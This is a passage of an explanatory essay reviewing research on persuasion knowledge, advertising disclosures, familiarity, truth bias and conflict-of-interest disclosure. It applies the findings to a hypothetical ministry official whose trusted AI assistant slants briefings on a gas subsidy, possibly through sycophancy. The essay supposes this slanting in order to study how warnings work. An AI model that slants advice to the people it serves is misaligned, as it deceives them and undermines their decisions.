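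The blog post also reports that persuasion knowledge had a larger effect when a pitch seemed personalised, when the product was unfamiliar, and when people could judge the product only by using it. The effect was larger for adults than for children, and for Americans than for people in the other countries studied. It was weaker when people were highly involved in the purchase.

Forewarnings, by contrast, worked best on topics that mattered to the listeners, probably because they opposed the message and used their extra effort to argue against it. The official is more like a shopper who cares about a purchase. That shopper wants to choose well and may use the extra effort to study the product, so the seller's motives influence the decision less.

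Fuller figures are available for one common way of triggering persuasion knowledge, labelling paid content as advertising. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content*, Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues (2020) combined 473 results from 61 papers on content such as product placements, advertorials and sponsored blog posts. Each result compares people who saw a disclosure with people who saw the same content without one. They report correlations, which the table also converts to d.

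| Outcome | r | d | Data sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising the content as advertising | .255 | 0.53 | 19 |
| Understanding its persuasive intent | .257 | 0.53 | 17 |
| Resistance, such as scepticism | .110 | 0.22 | 10 |
| Credibility | −.132 | −0.27 | 26 |
| Attitude to the brand | −.108 | −0.22 | 33 |
| Opinion of the source, such as the blogger | −.054 | −0.11 | 11 |
| Intention to buy or otherwise act | −.023 | −0.05 | 19 |

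The effects get smaller as the outcome gets closer to behaviour. Disclosures were fairly effective at telling people what they were looking at, made them like the brand a little less, and had almost no effect on what they intended to do. The effects on intentions and on opinions of the source are small enough to be due to chance. These figures are averages of very different results, so a particular disclosure could do much better or worse.

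Recognising an advertisement and understanding its intent turned out to have different consequences. Eisend and colleagues fitted a path model, a statistical method that estimates the strength of each link in a chain of possible causes. Recognising that something was an advertisement made people remember the brand better (.363) but had no reliable effect on how much they liked it (−.023). Understanding that it was trying to persuade them made them like the brand less (−.326) and did little for memory. Multiplying along the chain from disclosure through understanding to attitude gives

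.257 × −.326 = −.084,

which is about the size of the whole indirect effect of disclosure on attitude in the model (−.077). The remaining routes roughly cancel out.

The evidence for some of these links is weaker than the precise estimates make it seem. The estimate connecting recognition with understanding comes from only four results. Experimenters also randomly assigned who saw a disclosure but not who understood it, so people who already disliked a brand may simply have been quicker to see what it was trying to do. Still, the pattern makes sense, and it gives a reason to expect little from a notice that identifies a source without revealing what the source wants, such as a label identifying an AI.

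The wording of disclosures also mattered. Those that mentioned the intent to persuade or sponsor raised understanding by .449, compared with .203 for the others, though only six results tested such wording. Disclosures that used the word "advertising" raised recognition of advertising about twice as much as those that didn't (.418 against .204).

More surprisingly, disclosures that came after the content reduced liking for the brand by .348, while other disclosures reduced it by only .048. The gap was wider for credibility, at −.423 against −.014. One explanation is that people who learn of the persuasion afterwards try to correct an opinion they have already formed. They may also feel deceived, so a large drop could reflect punishment as much as correction. These studies didn't measure whether people corrected accurately, by removing only as much as the persuasion had added.

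The effect of disclosures on attitudes to brands also shrank by about .04 per year. At that rate, the average effect would have disappeared within three years of the typical study. Disclosures did not become less effective at helping people recognise advertising, so people seem to have kept recognising it but stopped minding it. This suggests that other notices may also lose their effect on attitudes if people see them every day.

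### The model after thirty years

The model remains the standard framework in its field, and researchers keep applying it to newer forms of marketing. For example, Pan, Blut and colleagues (2024) used it in *Influencer marketing effectiveness*, a meta-analysis of 251 papers. Isaac and Calder, who reviewed the model's first three decades, think this research has demonstrated many effects that apply to traditional advertising but has done less to explain them. They recommend borrowing from dual-process theories, which distinguish quick, automatic thinking from slow, deliberate thinking. Campbell and Kirmani's two steps are an early version of that idea.

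Persuasion knowledge lowered credibility in most of the disclosure studies but raised it in Isaac and Grayson's. The model allows for both results, since the outcome depends on what the target concludes about the tactic. But it is not much use for prediction until someone specifies when to expect each result.

Isaac and Calder also want researchers to move beyond traditional advertising to content marketing, in which companies publish material that people may want to read for its own sake, such as a recipe on a flour company's website. The recipe is closer to advice than an advertisement is, because the reader came for it and it may well be good.

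### What the model predicts for a familiar adviser

Unlike most people in this research, the official knows a lot about the persuader, nearly all of it good. Kirmani and Campbell point out that people do not expect persuasion from friends, relatives or teachers as they do from a shop assistant, so they tend to recognise it late. One student in their diary study remembered an older sister, in charge while their parents were away, offering a beer and a cigarette at a party. The offer seemed generous until the sister explained that now neither of them could tell their parents.

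So the model predicts that the official will usually not become suspicious, because she can see no motive, she is busy, and the briefing looks like the 200 before it. If she isn't suspicious, she won't use her persuasion knowledge, however good it is.

If she does notice something, her opinion of the assistant will affect how she interprets it. Ahluwalia and Burnkrant showed this in 2004 with rhetorical questions in advertisements. Among people who knew a lot about persuasion tactics, noticing the questions made the message more persuasive if they already liked the advertiser and less persuasive if they didn't. People who knew little about tactics showed no such difference. Similarly, an official who notices that the briefing always puts one option first may decide that the assistant is helpfully showing her the best one. The study is the clearest support in the consumer research for the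 idea that trust weakens a warning, but liking an advertiser is very different from having worked with an adviser for a year.

She is also likely to act as a seeker. Kirmani and Campbell expect people in friendly, long-running relationships with a salesperson, such as a personal shopper, to do more to maintain the relationship and less to damage it. An official in that position would ask the assistant for the case against the subsidy before going elsewhere. That is sensible if the adviser is biased but answers honestly. If the adviser is slanted on this particular question, however, she may get a weak version of the opposing case and come away more confident.

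Once she does come to see the briefings as persuasion, her reaction could be severe. Kirmani and Campbell speculate that people resent persuasion more when they discover it late, in a relationship where they did not expect it. The large effects of disclosures that came after the content are consistent with this. She might then distrust all 200 briefings, including the many that were sound.

The model also bears on what the security office should have told her. If busy people become suspicious when they think of a motive but not when they think of a tactic, then telling her "the company behind this assistant has invested in gas storage" should make her more suspicious than telling her "watch the order of the options". She would still need to know about the tactic to find the slant, so the best warning would include both. But if the slant comes from training data or sycophancy, there is no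 motive to report, and an accurate warning would give her very little to apply her persuasion knowledge to.

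## Does a warning still work when the source is familiar and liked?

Appealing speakers can become more persuasive by announcing that they want to persuade. The psychologists Judson Mills and Elliot Aronson found this in their 1965 paper *Opinion Change as a Function of the Communicator's Attractiveness and Desire to Influence*. The same young woman spoke to audiences of male college students, using clothes and make-up to look attractive to some and unattractive to others. She told some audiences, but not others, that she very much wanted to change their opinions. Declaring this aim helped her change more opinions when she looked attractive, but not when she looked unattractive.

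The speaker announced that she intended to persuade her listeners, a warning that usually makes a stranger less persuasive. She was a stranger to them, so her personal appeal must have been why the warning didn't have that effect. But she was one woman speaking to young men, who may have wanted to please her.

Reinhard, Messner and Sporer (2006) examined the question in selling in *Explicit Persuasive Intent and Its Impact on Success at Persuasion*. Attractive salespeople did better when they were open about wanting to influence the customer. The paper also tested likeableness, with similar results. Likeableness is closer to the case of an adviser, since people can like a family doctor for years without thinking about the doctor's looks.

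Messner, Reinhard and Sporer (2008), in *Compliance through direct persuasive appeals*, measured whether people followed a speaker's recommendation, since what people do may differ from the opinions they report. Participants followed an attractive woman's advice more often when she was open about wanting to change their behaviour. The same openness made them less likely to follow an unattractive woman's advice.

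### Why openness can help a liked source

Messner and colleagues explain these results by the motives that listeners attribute to the speaker. When a speaker announces an intent to persuade, listeners ask why, and they infer the reason from their opinion of the speaker. If a financial adviser opens a meeting with "I'm going to try to talk you out of keeping all this in cash," a client who likes him will probably hear frankness and concern, while one who finds him slippery will hear the start of a sales pitch.

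In the 2008 experiment, the speaker's perceived selfishness statistically accounted for the effect on compliance. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the researchers controlled the speaker's looks and words but not what people thought of her motives. Some people may have decided to comply first and thought kindly of her afterwards.

The answer seems to depend on how much thought people give the message. Reinhard and Messner (2009), in *The effects of source likeability and need for cognition on advertising effectiveness*, studied open attempts at persuasion in advertising and found that a likeable endorser helped only with people who don't much enjoy thinking hard. People who do enjoy it judged the product by their own favourable or unfavourable thoughts about it.

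Chaiken (1980) found a similar split by giving some students a reason to think about a message. The message contained either two or six arguments and came from a likeable or an unlikeable writer. Students who expected to discuss its topic later were swayed by the number of arguments but not by the writer's likeability. The reverse was true of students who expected to discuss a different topic.

These two studies give some reason to expect that liking will weaken a warning less for a senior official than for a shopper. The official has to defend her decision on the gas subsidy to a minister, much as Chaiken's first group expected to discuss their topic. But on a day when she has six briefings to read before lunch, she may read more like the second group.

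Being open about wanting to persuade can also hurt a source with good credentials. *'I Want to Persuade You!'* (Schindler, Reinhard and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment in which some communicators had a history of social engagement, such as voluntary work. In ordinary marketing, these communicators did better when they said they wanted to persuade. When the campaign was linked to a charity, openness hurt them but helped communicators without such a history. Perhaps a volunteer who openly pushes a charity product seems to be exploiting a good reputation. The pattern is complicated, so it should be replicated before anyone relies on it.

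Reinhard and Messner worked on all four later studies, so other research groups would need to find the same pattern, preferably with sources whom people have known for more than a few hours.

### Familiarity is different from liking

Familiarity is distinct from liking and can make a source more persuasive on its own. In *Prior Source Exposure and Persuasion*, Weisbuch, Mackie and Garcia-Marques (2003) exposed some participants to a source subliminally (without their awareness) and later gave them a persuasive message from that source. The earlier exposure made the source more persuasive, but increased liking did not explain the effect. The researchers' explanation is that people feel a faint sense of ease when they see the source again and mistake it for a sign that the message is good.

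A study of HIV risk tested familiarity against an explicit warning. In the 1980s, the US Surgeon General had advised people to know their sexual partners. Swann, Silvera and Proske (1995), in *On "Knowing Your Partner"*, suspected that getting to know someone might make people feel safer than they were. They showed students footage of a woman who had HIV but looked healthy, and asked how likely she was to have it. Before the students answered, the experimenter told them that half of the people on the tapes were HIV-positive.

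| What the students saw | Estimated chance that she had HIV | Feeling of having got to know her (9-point scale) | Liking (9-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still picture, 2 seconds | 50.3% | 1.59 | 5.09 |
| Still picture, 1 minute | 49.7% | 1.93 | 5.04 |
| Her background and interests, 1 minute | 36.3% | 3.67 | 5.86 |
| Her account of having HIV, 1 minute | 65.3% | 3.33 | 5.86 |
| Both accounts, 2 minutes | 60.2% | 4.14 | 6.32 |

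Students who had seen only a picture gave the figure from the warning, which was the sensible answer. A minute of small talk lowered the estimate by 14 percentage points, though it contained nothing relevant to HIV. To check that it was irrelevant, Swann and colleagues asked 39 other people whether each statement on the tape affected the risk. They then cut the two statements whose relevance was in doubt (that she came from a small town in Maine and from an upper-middle-class family), and 17 new viewers gave much the same answers as the earlier ones.

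Liking is unlikely to explain the drop. The students who heard the small talk did not like her reliably more than those who had glimpsed her picture, but they felt they knew her much better. Seeing her face for a full minute had no effect, so knowing ordinary things about her apparently made her seem safe.

This experiment is a limited test of warnings. Each group had only about 21 students, and the warning came after the tape, so it was not a forewarning. The experiment shows that familiarity can move people's judgments away from what a warning told them. Because every student was warned, it can't show whether they would have done even worse without the warning. The figures for her own account of her infection are also strange. Most people who hear someone describe having HIV should put the chance well above 65%, so some students may have treated the experimenter's 50% as the official answer.

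### Truth bias in close relationships

The same paper reports an experiment on lying. Each of 103 students asked another student eight questions about sexual history and drug use. The other student lied in half of the answers, and the interviewer knew that some would be false. Before the interview, some interviewers had chatted with the other student for ten minutes, while the rest had sat alone.

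The interviewers believed 68.4% of the answers. They recognised 70.1% of the true answers but only 33.7% of the lies. Since half the answers were lies, their overall accuracy was

(70.1 + 33.7) / 2 = 51.9%,

about as good as tossing a coin. They thought they had got 70% right. Those who had chatted first liked the other person more and felt that they knew them better, but they were no better at spotting lies. They were no more trusting either. Swann and colleagues suggest that judging every answer as soon as they heard it kept their attention on the answer and off the person. If so, an official might protect herself against familiarity by judging a briefing one claim at a time before forming a view of the whole.

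Truth bias is the tendency to believe people whether or not they are honest. Steven McCornack and Malcolm Parks, who introduced the term, proposed in 1986 that the bias grows as a relationship develops. In their account, partners become more confident that they can read each other, so they presume honesty more readily and miss more lies. Swann and colleagues cite several studies in which people's confidence rose with closeness while their accuracy stayed level or fell.

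However, knowing someone's habits can evidently make it easier to tell when they are being deceptive. In *Examinations of the Deception Attribution Process of Friends and Intimates*, a Purdue University dissertation, Comadena found that intimates were generally better than friends at detecting deception about both facts and feelings. But Comadena compared only people who were close to some degree, so the result may not extend to the difference between an acquaintance and a stranger.

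Closeness might also matter only when there is something to be suspicious about. In an experiment in *Motivated Interpretations of Deceptive Information*, participants judged whether a partner had honestly reported the roll of a die. The researchers described the partner to some participants as a close friend and to others as a stranger. When the reported roll was low, the description made no difference, and about 90% of the judgements were that the report was honest. When the roll was high, as a cheat's report would be, participants were more suspicious of the stranger. The friends were imaginary, but the result fits the explanation from motives, because participants had no need to excuse a friend for a report that nobody has a reason to fake.

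### What suspicion does to accuracy

A warning might help couples who believe each other too easily. McCornack and Timothy Levine tested this with 107 dating couples in *When lovers become leery* (1990). They made some people suspicious of their partner and found that, under certain conditions, this substantially improved how well they detected the partner's lies. How suspicious people were by nature also mattered.

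Levine (2021), in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, interprets that experiment less hopefully. The warning reduced truth bias without removing it, a result Kim and Levine later repeated. But suspicion makes people better at recognising lies and worse at recognising truths, and in the usual experiments the gains and losses cancel out.

They cancel because about half of the statements in those experiments are lies. Advisers are rarely that bad. Take the briefing with forty statements, of which two are slanted, and suppose that a warning makes the official ten percentage points more likely to doubt any statement. On average she will doubt another

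38 × 0.10 = 3.8

sound statements and catch another

2 × 0.10 = 0.2

slanted ones. The warning has plainly worked, in the sense that she believes less, but she now has a worse picture of the gas market. For a persuader who lies half the time, the same increase in doubt would do as much good as harm.

Levine now calls truth bias a default rather than a fault, because most of what people tell each other is honest and believing it is usually right. *Increasing skepticism toward potential liars* cites the standard figure from Bond and DePaulo's meta-analysis of more than 200 studies, in which people without special training correctly told lies from truths 54% of the time. But Levine argues that deliberate thought makes people much more accurate outside the laboratory, when they can check facts, consider motives and draw on what they already know. A warning to a couple or an official should therefore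 be more useful if it prompts them to look something up than if it leaves them to study the speaker's tone of voice.

These studies don't test whether familiarity weakens a warning, which is the question that matters most for advisers. Swann and colleagues varied how familiar the person was but warned everyone, while McCornack and Levine varied the warning but tested only couples. Answering the question would require an experiment that varies both.

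### Followers and influencers

Social media influencers come closer to that test. Many followers form a parasocial relationship with an influencer, a one-sided bond in which they feel they know someone who has never heard of them. The influencer's posts often carry a label disclosing that a company paid for them, so someone who has followed an influencer daily for years may see these labels every week.

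In their meta-analysis of influencer marketing, Pan and colleagues found that followers' sense of belonging to an influencer's community was the strongest influence on their attitudes and on engagement, such as liking and commenting on posts. This sense of belonging mattered less for buying. Intentions to buy depended more on how informative and enjoyable the posts were, and purchases depended most on how the influencer communicated with followers.

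*A Meta-analysis of the Effectiveness of Social Media Influencers* (Barari, Eisend and Jain, 2025) combined 135 experiments that compared influencers with other ways of promoting a brand. Influencers were more effective than celebrities or the brand's own posts, and their effect came through their credibility and attractiveness. Influencers with small and medium-sized followings were better at getting engagement, while those with large followings had more effect on intentions to buy. Bonds are probably closer in small communities, so closeness may produce comments more readily than sales.

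Disclosure has less consistent effects. In some of the studies that Pan and colleagues reviewed, disclosing sponsorship lowered people's opinion of a product or their intention to buy it, and in others it had the opposite effect. One explanation for the favourable results is that followers take the disclosure as a sign of honesty, which is also the explanation for Mills and Aronson's finding about an attractive speaker.

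Pan and colleagues' analysis cannot settle whether the favourable results come from devoted followers and the unfavourable ones from everyone else, though that is a natural guess. They treated disclosure and belonging as separate influences and tested whether the effects changed with the type of platform and product, but not whether a disclosure has less effect on people with a stronger bond.

Even a study that did so would have trouble establishing cause and effect. Researchers can decide at random who sees a disclosure, but they can't randomly assign people to watch someone's videos for three years. Devoted followers probably share the influencer's tastes, so they might still want the advertised shoes after a disclosure simply because they like the shoes.

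Followers may also notice the label without minding it, as seems to have happened with other advertising labels. *The Effect of Influencer Image Types on Purchase Intention* distinguishes conceptual persuasion knowledge, which is recognising an attempt to persuade, from evaluative persuasion knowledge, which is reacting critically to it. A fan who recognises the advertisement but thinks "she has to earn a living" has only the conceptual kind. A clearer label would change nothing for this fan, yet a researcher who asked only whether people had recognised the advertisement would count the label as a success.

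### From liked strangers to advisers

The experiments on announced intent support only the claim that someone people like can gain by being open about wanting to persuade them. They don't show that liking protects a source when the warning comes from somebody else. Mills and Aronson's speaker was credited with frankness because she volunteered her intent. The ministry's assistant did not disclose its slant, and the official heard about it from the security office.

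The persuader gave the warning in all of these experiments, so they also can't show whether a third party's warning would lead her to excuse the assistant or to judge it more harshly than she would judge a stranger.

A liked adviser can also exploit the trust that openness creates, since an adviser with a hidden interest can announce an intention to persuade as easily as an honest one. If the assistant's briefing opened with "I will try to convince you that the subsidy is worth it", the official would know which side the assistant favored, but she might also trust the briefing more without having learned anything about its accuracy.

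Unlike looks and charm, an adviser's track record can help the listener judge whether the advice is good. Laboratory findings on attractiveness are therefore poor evidence that trust in an adviser works in the same irrational way.

Being likeable may do little to make an expert more persuasive. *Likeability and Expert Persuasion* reports experiments in which expert witnesses were less persuasive when they were dislikeable but not more persuasive when they were likeable, probably because people assume that experts are pleasant until they learn otherwise. Better evidence was more persuasive however likeable the expert was. If people treat expert advisers the same way, liking an adviser should do little to make bad evidence persuasive to someone who examines it.

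A weak argument can even hurt an expert's persuasiveness more than a likeable person's. *Sequential information processing in persuasion* proposes that people expect convincing evidence from an expert but only a friendly manner from someone likeable. A weak argument from the expert then violates their expectations and can move them away from the expert's position. On this account, the official could forgive a pleasant colleague for a weak paragraph about gas prices but hold the same paragraph against an assistant she relies on for accuracy, provided she noticed that it was weak.

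Familiarity may make people less likely to question what an adviser means. Savitsky, Keysar and colleagues (2010), in *The closeness-communication bias*, argue that people overestimate how well they communicate with those close to them. In one of their experiments, participants followed directions from a friend or a stranger who could not see everything the participants could. They were more likely to reach for an object only they could see when the directions came from a friend, apparently because they had stopped keeping track of what the other person knew, which people know they have to do with strangers. An official who has read 200 briefings from the same assistant may similarly assume that she knows what it means by "expected cost", and never ask which costs it left out.

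## What happens when a professional adviser discloses a conflict of interest?

Doctors, brokers and other professionals often have to tell clients when they stand to gain from their own advice. Such a disclosure warns clients about a real motive in an adviser who is useful to them, so research on it is closer to the ministry official's case than experiments with a stranger's tape recording are. This research has also found that a disclosure can leave the client worse off.

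A disclosure helps only if the client judges how far the motive has distorted the advice and corrects for it, and the adviser keeps giving the same advice as before. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested this with jars of coins, and *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) tested it with house prices. The figures below come from Cain's doctoral dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, which describes both experiments in detail.

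### Coins and houses

In the coin experiment, 147 students acted as either advisers or estimators. The estimators guessed the value of six jars of coins, and saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away. The advisers could examine the jars closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30. They wrote down a suggested value, which the experimenter passed to an estimator chosen at random in each round.

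Estimators earned $5 for a guess within 50 cents of the true value, less for a worse guess, and nothing if they were more than $5 out. Some advisers were paid on the same scale. The rest had a conflict of interest because they earned more the further the estimator guessed above the true value, up to $5.50. Only some of the estimators with a conflicted adviser saw a note, in bold type under the adviser's suggestion, explaining that the adviser's pay depended on how high their estimate was.

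The house experiment had 261 participants and used the sale prices of four homes in Pittsburgh. Estimators had a photograph, a map and basic facts about each house. Advisers also had each house's tax valuation and the prices of similar homes nearby. Each estimator kept the same adviser for all four houses. Advisers who had to disclose a conflict copied the disclosure by hand.

| Average | No conflict | Conflict, not disclosed | Conflict, disclosed |
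|---|---|---|---|
| Coins: advice (true value $18.16) | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Coins: estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Coins: estimator's pay per jar | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Coins: adviser's pay per jar | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |
| Houses: advice (true price $190,384) | $204,331 | $236,138 | $255,394 |
| Houses: estimate | $202,529 | $221,209 | $229,605 |
| Houses: estimator's pay per house | $1.86 | $1.37 | $0.87 |
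| Houses: adviser's pay per house | $1.86 | $2.67 | $2.98 |

Disclosure made the advice worse. Advisers also gave a private estimate, with a bonus for accuracy, so Cain could separate exaggeration from honest mistakes. Their suggested values for a jar were $3.32 above their private estimates when the conflict stayed hidden and $7.10 above when they had to disclose it. For houses, the exaggeration rose from about $31,000 to $52,000.

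The estimators did correct for this, but too little. Compared with pairs who had no conflict, disclosed advice on houses was about $51,000 higher and the resulting estimates were about $27,000 higher, so the share of the bias that got through was

(229,605 − 202,529) / (255,394 − 204,331) = 53%.

With disclosure, the share for coins was 51%. Without disclosure, the shares were 59% for houses and 71% for coins. These rough figures suggest that estimators became more resistant after a disclosure, but that the extra exaggeration more than cancelled the benefit.

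Estimators who knew about the conflict earned 36% less per house than those who didn't, and 21% less per jar, although the result for jars is borderline (p = .052). The advisers' extra earnings could be due to chance in both experiments.

In the coin experiment, the average estimate with disclosure was almost exactly right, because people tended to guess too low and the inflated advice pulled them up. They still lost money because their individual guesses were less accurate, missing by $6.69 on average compared with $5.14. Probably some of them ignored the advice and others accepted most of it. The house experiment mostly avoids this problem because people's own guesses were fairly accurate.

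In the later rounds of both experiments, everyone learned the true value of the previous jar or house. This feedback did not noticeably help the estimators, but two or three rounds gave them little to learn from.

Sah later repeated the main experiment of the 2011 paper and confirmed that disclosure makes advisers exaggerate more. But according to FORRT's replication database entry *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, Sah found little or no sign that disclosure made recipients less accurate or made them discount the advice more. Sah describes the original results for recipients as similarly weak, though Cain's dissertation reports that disclosure reliably reduced their pay in the house experiment. So there is good evidence that disclosure can worsen advice, but weaker evidence that it harms the client overall.

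### Why the advice gets worse and the correction falls short

*The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) gives two reasons why advisers exaggerate more after disclosing a conflict of interest. One is strategic exaggeration, in which advisers expect the client to discount their advice and inflate it to compensate. The other is moral licensing, in which advisers feel freer to mislead a client who has had fair warning.

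The evidence for strategic exaggeration is mixed. In a follow-up experiment, many of the advisers who changed their advice after a disclosure made it more biased, but a smaller group made it less biased, apparently because they thought an informed client would dismiss an extreme figure. Moral licensing has clearer support, since people judged misleading advice less unethical when a disclosure came first.

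A number can influence people, including clients, even after they learn that it is worthless, an effect called anchoring. Cain and Moore tested whether a warning about manipulation would prevent it. They asked 112 students to estimate quantities such as the population of the United States, then 281 million, after showing them a figure that was 50% too high or too low. Some students learned that the figure came from someone trying to raise or lower their answer. Others read that it was random, or that its source might have been trying to influence them one way or another. The figures strongly affected the answers, and none of the warnings made a detectable difference.

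This is close to a forewarning experiment, and the warning even included the direction of the bias. The warning may have failed because most students had no good estimate of their own to use instead. Someone who knows that a figure is too high still has to decide how much to subtract. Clients have the same difficulty when an adviser discloses a commission, since the disclosure rarely indicates how much the commission has affected the advice.

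### The pressure to comply

In the coin and house experiments, advisers and clients worked in separate cubicles. *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) tested advice given face to face. Members of the public chose between two dice with different prizes for each number. Die A was clearly better. In a pilot test, 98% of people preferred it, and on average they would have paid about $30 for all its prizes, compared with $11 for all of die B's. The choosers could see all the prizes, and a stranger acting as their adviser recommended a die and watched them choose. Advisers with a conflict got a roll of their own only if the chooser took die B.

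When these advisers recommended die B, 53% of choosers took it if they didn't know about the conflict, and 81% took it if the adviser had disclosed it. Yet disclosure lowered choosers' trust: their agreement that the adviser had put their interests first fell from 3.35 to 2.86 on a five-point scale. They were also less pleased with their choice. Disclosure still increased compliance when the top prize was raised to $50 (from 36% to 82%) and when only the adviser knew what one of the prizes was, which gave the adviser some expertise (from 64% to 87%).

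When an adviser discloses a conflict of interest, both people know that the adviser will gain if the advice is followed. The recommendation then sounds like a request for a favour, which people find hard to refuse face to face. Sah and colleagues call this the panhandler effect. Advisees who heard a disclosure reported feeling more pressure to help the adviser and more discomfort about saying no.

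*The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023) describes another source of pressure, insinuation anxiety, which is the client's worry that turning down the advice will look like an accusation of bias. A patient can decline to join a drug trial for many reasons, such as being satisfied with the current drug. But if the doctor has just mentioned a referral fee, the refusal may seem to mean "I think you're doing this for the money".

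Sah and colleagues looked for both pressures on a ferry between Long Island and Connecticut. A man in business clothes offered more than 250 passengers $5 to complete a short survey, then let them swap the money for a lottery worth slightly less on average. Only 8% took the lottery when he made no recommendation, and 20% did when he recommended it. When he also disclosed that he would get a bonus if they took it, 42% did, although they trusted him less. The increase after disclosure came from women, who took the lottery 47% of the time, compared with 15% when they heard only the recommendation. There was no increase among men. The researchers had not predicted this difference, so it might not recur with another adviser.

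The pressure to comply after a disclosure does not always outweigh the loss of trust. In another experiment, people imagined that they had arthritis and listened to a recording of a rheumatologist they had supposedly known for three years. When he disclosed a referral fee for a drug trial, they trusted him less and felt more insinuation anxiety, but they were about as willing to enter the trial as people who heard no disclosure. In similar experiments with other imagined doctors, disclosure made people less willing to follow the advice. People who only imagine a visit may underestimate how awkward it would feel to refuse a doctor in person, or the pressure may be weaker when the decision concerns their own health.

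### What eased the pressure

Sah and colleagues tested several remedies in the dice experiments. The table shows how many choosers took the worse die after an adviser with a conflict of interest recommended it.

| How the chooser learned of the conflict and decided | Took the worse die |
|---|---|
| **Experiment 3** | |
| Adviser disclosed it | 84% |
| Experimenters disclosed it in a private note | 52% |
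| **Experiment 4** | |
| Adviser disclosed it | 92% |
| Private note, and adviser knew about the note | 72% |
| Private note, and adviser did not know | 47% |
| **Experiment 5** | |
| Adviser disclosed it, chooser decided in front of adviser | 88% |
| The same choosers after reconsidering alone | 50% |
| Adviser disclosed it, chooser decided alone | 59% |

Participants who received advice trusted it about equally whether the adviser or a third party disclosed the conflict. Disclosure by a third party therefore seems to warn clients just as well while putting less pressure on them. It worked best when the adviser didn't know the client had been told, presumably because the adviser then couldn't infer from a refusal what the client thought of them.

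These remedies look less impressive when compared with no disclosure at all. In the fifth experiment, 15% of people who heard no disclosure took the worse die when they decided alone, compared with 59% of those who heard one. Privacy reduced the pressure, but disclosure still led to worse choices than no disclosure. The third and fourth experiments had no group without a disclosure, so they can't show whether a third party's warning is better than no warning. The groups were also small, at roughly 20 to 40 people each.

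### When a disclosure sounds like a qualification

Some disclosures increase trust. Sah, Fagerlin and Ubel (2016), in *Effect of physician disclosure of specialty bias on patient trust*, studied conversations in which surgeons told men they had localised prostate cancer. Surgery and radiation have similar results for this disease, and specialists tend to favour the treatment they provide. Some of the surgeons admitted this bias with remarks such as "I'm a surgeon, so I'm biased toward surgery".

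Sah's 2023 review reports figures from more than 250 recorded consultations at four US veterans' hospitals. Six months later, 71% of the patients whose surgeon had admitted a bias had chosen surgery, compared with 26% of the others. The two groups had not differed noticeably in their preferences before the consultation. But the surgeons decided for themselves whether to mention their bias, and those who did may also have recommended surgery more warmly.

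A randomised experiment found a much smaller effect. About 450 men watched videos of an actor playing a surgeon, and 74% of those who heard him admit a bias chose surgery, compared with 65% of those who didn't. The men who heard the admission also thought he was more expert. Surgical training gives a doctor both the bias and the expertise, so a patient who hears about the bias may think of the expertise.

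*Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue* (Sah, Malaviya and Thompson, 2018) reports a similar effect with a blog post about a website for renting flats. Readers who saw that the website had paid the blogger considered her more expert and were more likely to take her advice. Fewer than half of them could remember the disclosure. When readers had to write down their thoughts about the disclosure, it helped the blogger less, but they were often still at least as persuaded as readers who saw no disclosure. On average, sponsorship labels slightly lower credibility, so this result is probably an exception that depends on how quickly people read.

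### Patients and their own doctors and dentists

None of these experiments involved an adviser whom the client had known for years. Surveys suggest people make an exception for their own adviser. Cain cites research by Gibbons and colleagues (1998) in which many patients accepted that gifts from drug companies might sway doctors in general, but few could imagine their own doctor being affected. Loewenstein and colleagues cite a 2006 survey about cancer trials in which more than 90% of patients had little or no worry about researchers' financial ties to drug companies.

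People may also accept more expensive advice from someone they know well. Schwartz, Luce and Ariely reported in 2011 that the longer dental patients had known their dentist, the more expensive the treatment they chose. This could be because a relationship makes refusal harder, but dentists may also have better reasons to recommend a crown to patients they have treated for years, and patients who dislike expensive treatment may have already left. The finding also concerns relationships without a warning, so it can't show whether disclosure works less well on long-standing patients than on new ones.

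The best evidence on real patients comes from a randomised experiment by Rose, Sah and colleagues (2021) at the Cleveland Clinic, a large US hospital group. The clinic had introduced a policy of telling patients about any financial relationship of $20,000 or more between their doctor and industry. About 1,900 patients at two outpatient clinics took part. Before their appointment, some got a letter that disclosed the relationship and explained the risks and benefits of such ties. The others got only the usual appointment letter.

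Sah reports that 57% of patients knew about their doctor's financial ties when surveyed after the appointment. But patients who got the disclosure letter trusted their doctor and the hospital as much as patients who didn't, and they missed or cancelled appointments no more often. Of those who remembered the letter, 6% felt that it had affected their opinion of their doctor.

The letter followed most of the advice from the dice experiments, since it came from the hospital and gave patients time to think at home. The study was also large enough to detect even a small loss of trust. Sah's explanation is that patients avoid doubting a doctor they need, because finding another is hard when they are ill.

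That may be right, but the experiment doesn't support the idea that a long relationship protects the doctor. The result was the same among new patients, who had no personal history with the doctor to weigh against the letter. They may have trusted the hospital's reputation or a referral, or thought that $20,000 from a device maker was normal for a leading specialist. The researchers measured trust and attendance, so patients might still have questioned a particular prescription without thinking less of the doctor.

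Far fewer people see a disclosure when they have to look it up. The United States publishes industry payments to doctors under a 2010 law, but in a 2017 study that Sah cites, only 8% of participants managed to find their own doctor on a website that lists the payments.

### When disclosure has helped

Cain and colleagues found that when people heard from two advisers, one with a conflict and one without, disclosure helped them give the conflicted advice less weight. People who heard only the conflicted adviser took the advice almost at face value, with or without a disclosure. But Loewenstein and colleagues report that disclosure helped only when four conditions held together: the client knew that one adviser was unbiased, the client knew that the other had a conflict, the conflicted advice was visibly biased, and both pieces of advice arrived at the same time. A patient who gets a second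 opinion three weeks later would not meet the last condition.

Other researchers changed the consequences of giving biased advice. Church and Kuang (2009) found that disclosure could reduce bias when clients were able to punish a biased adviser. Koch and Schmidt (2010) found that it could help when the same adviser and client dealt with each other repeatedly and reputation mattered. The pairs in the house experiment also stayed together, but only for four rounds, and an estimator who felt cheated could not switch advisers.

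Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, studied a market for advice on coin jars in which advisers had a reputation to protect. They conclude that mandatory disclosure can still worsen the problem of conflicts of interest, and that it may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

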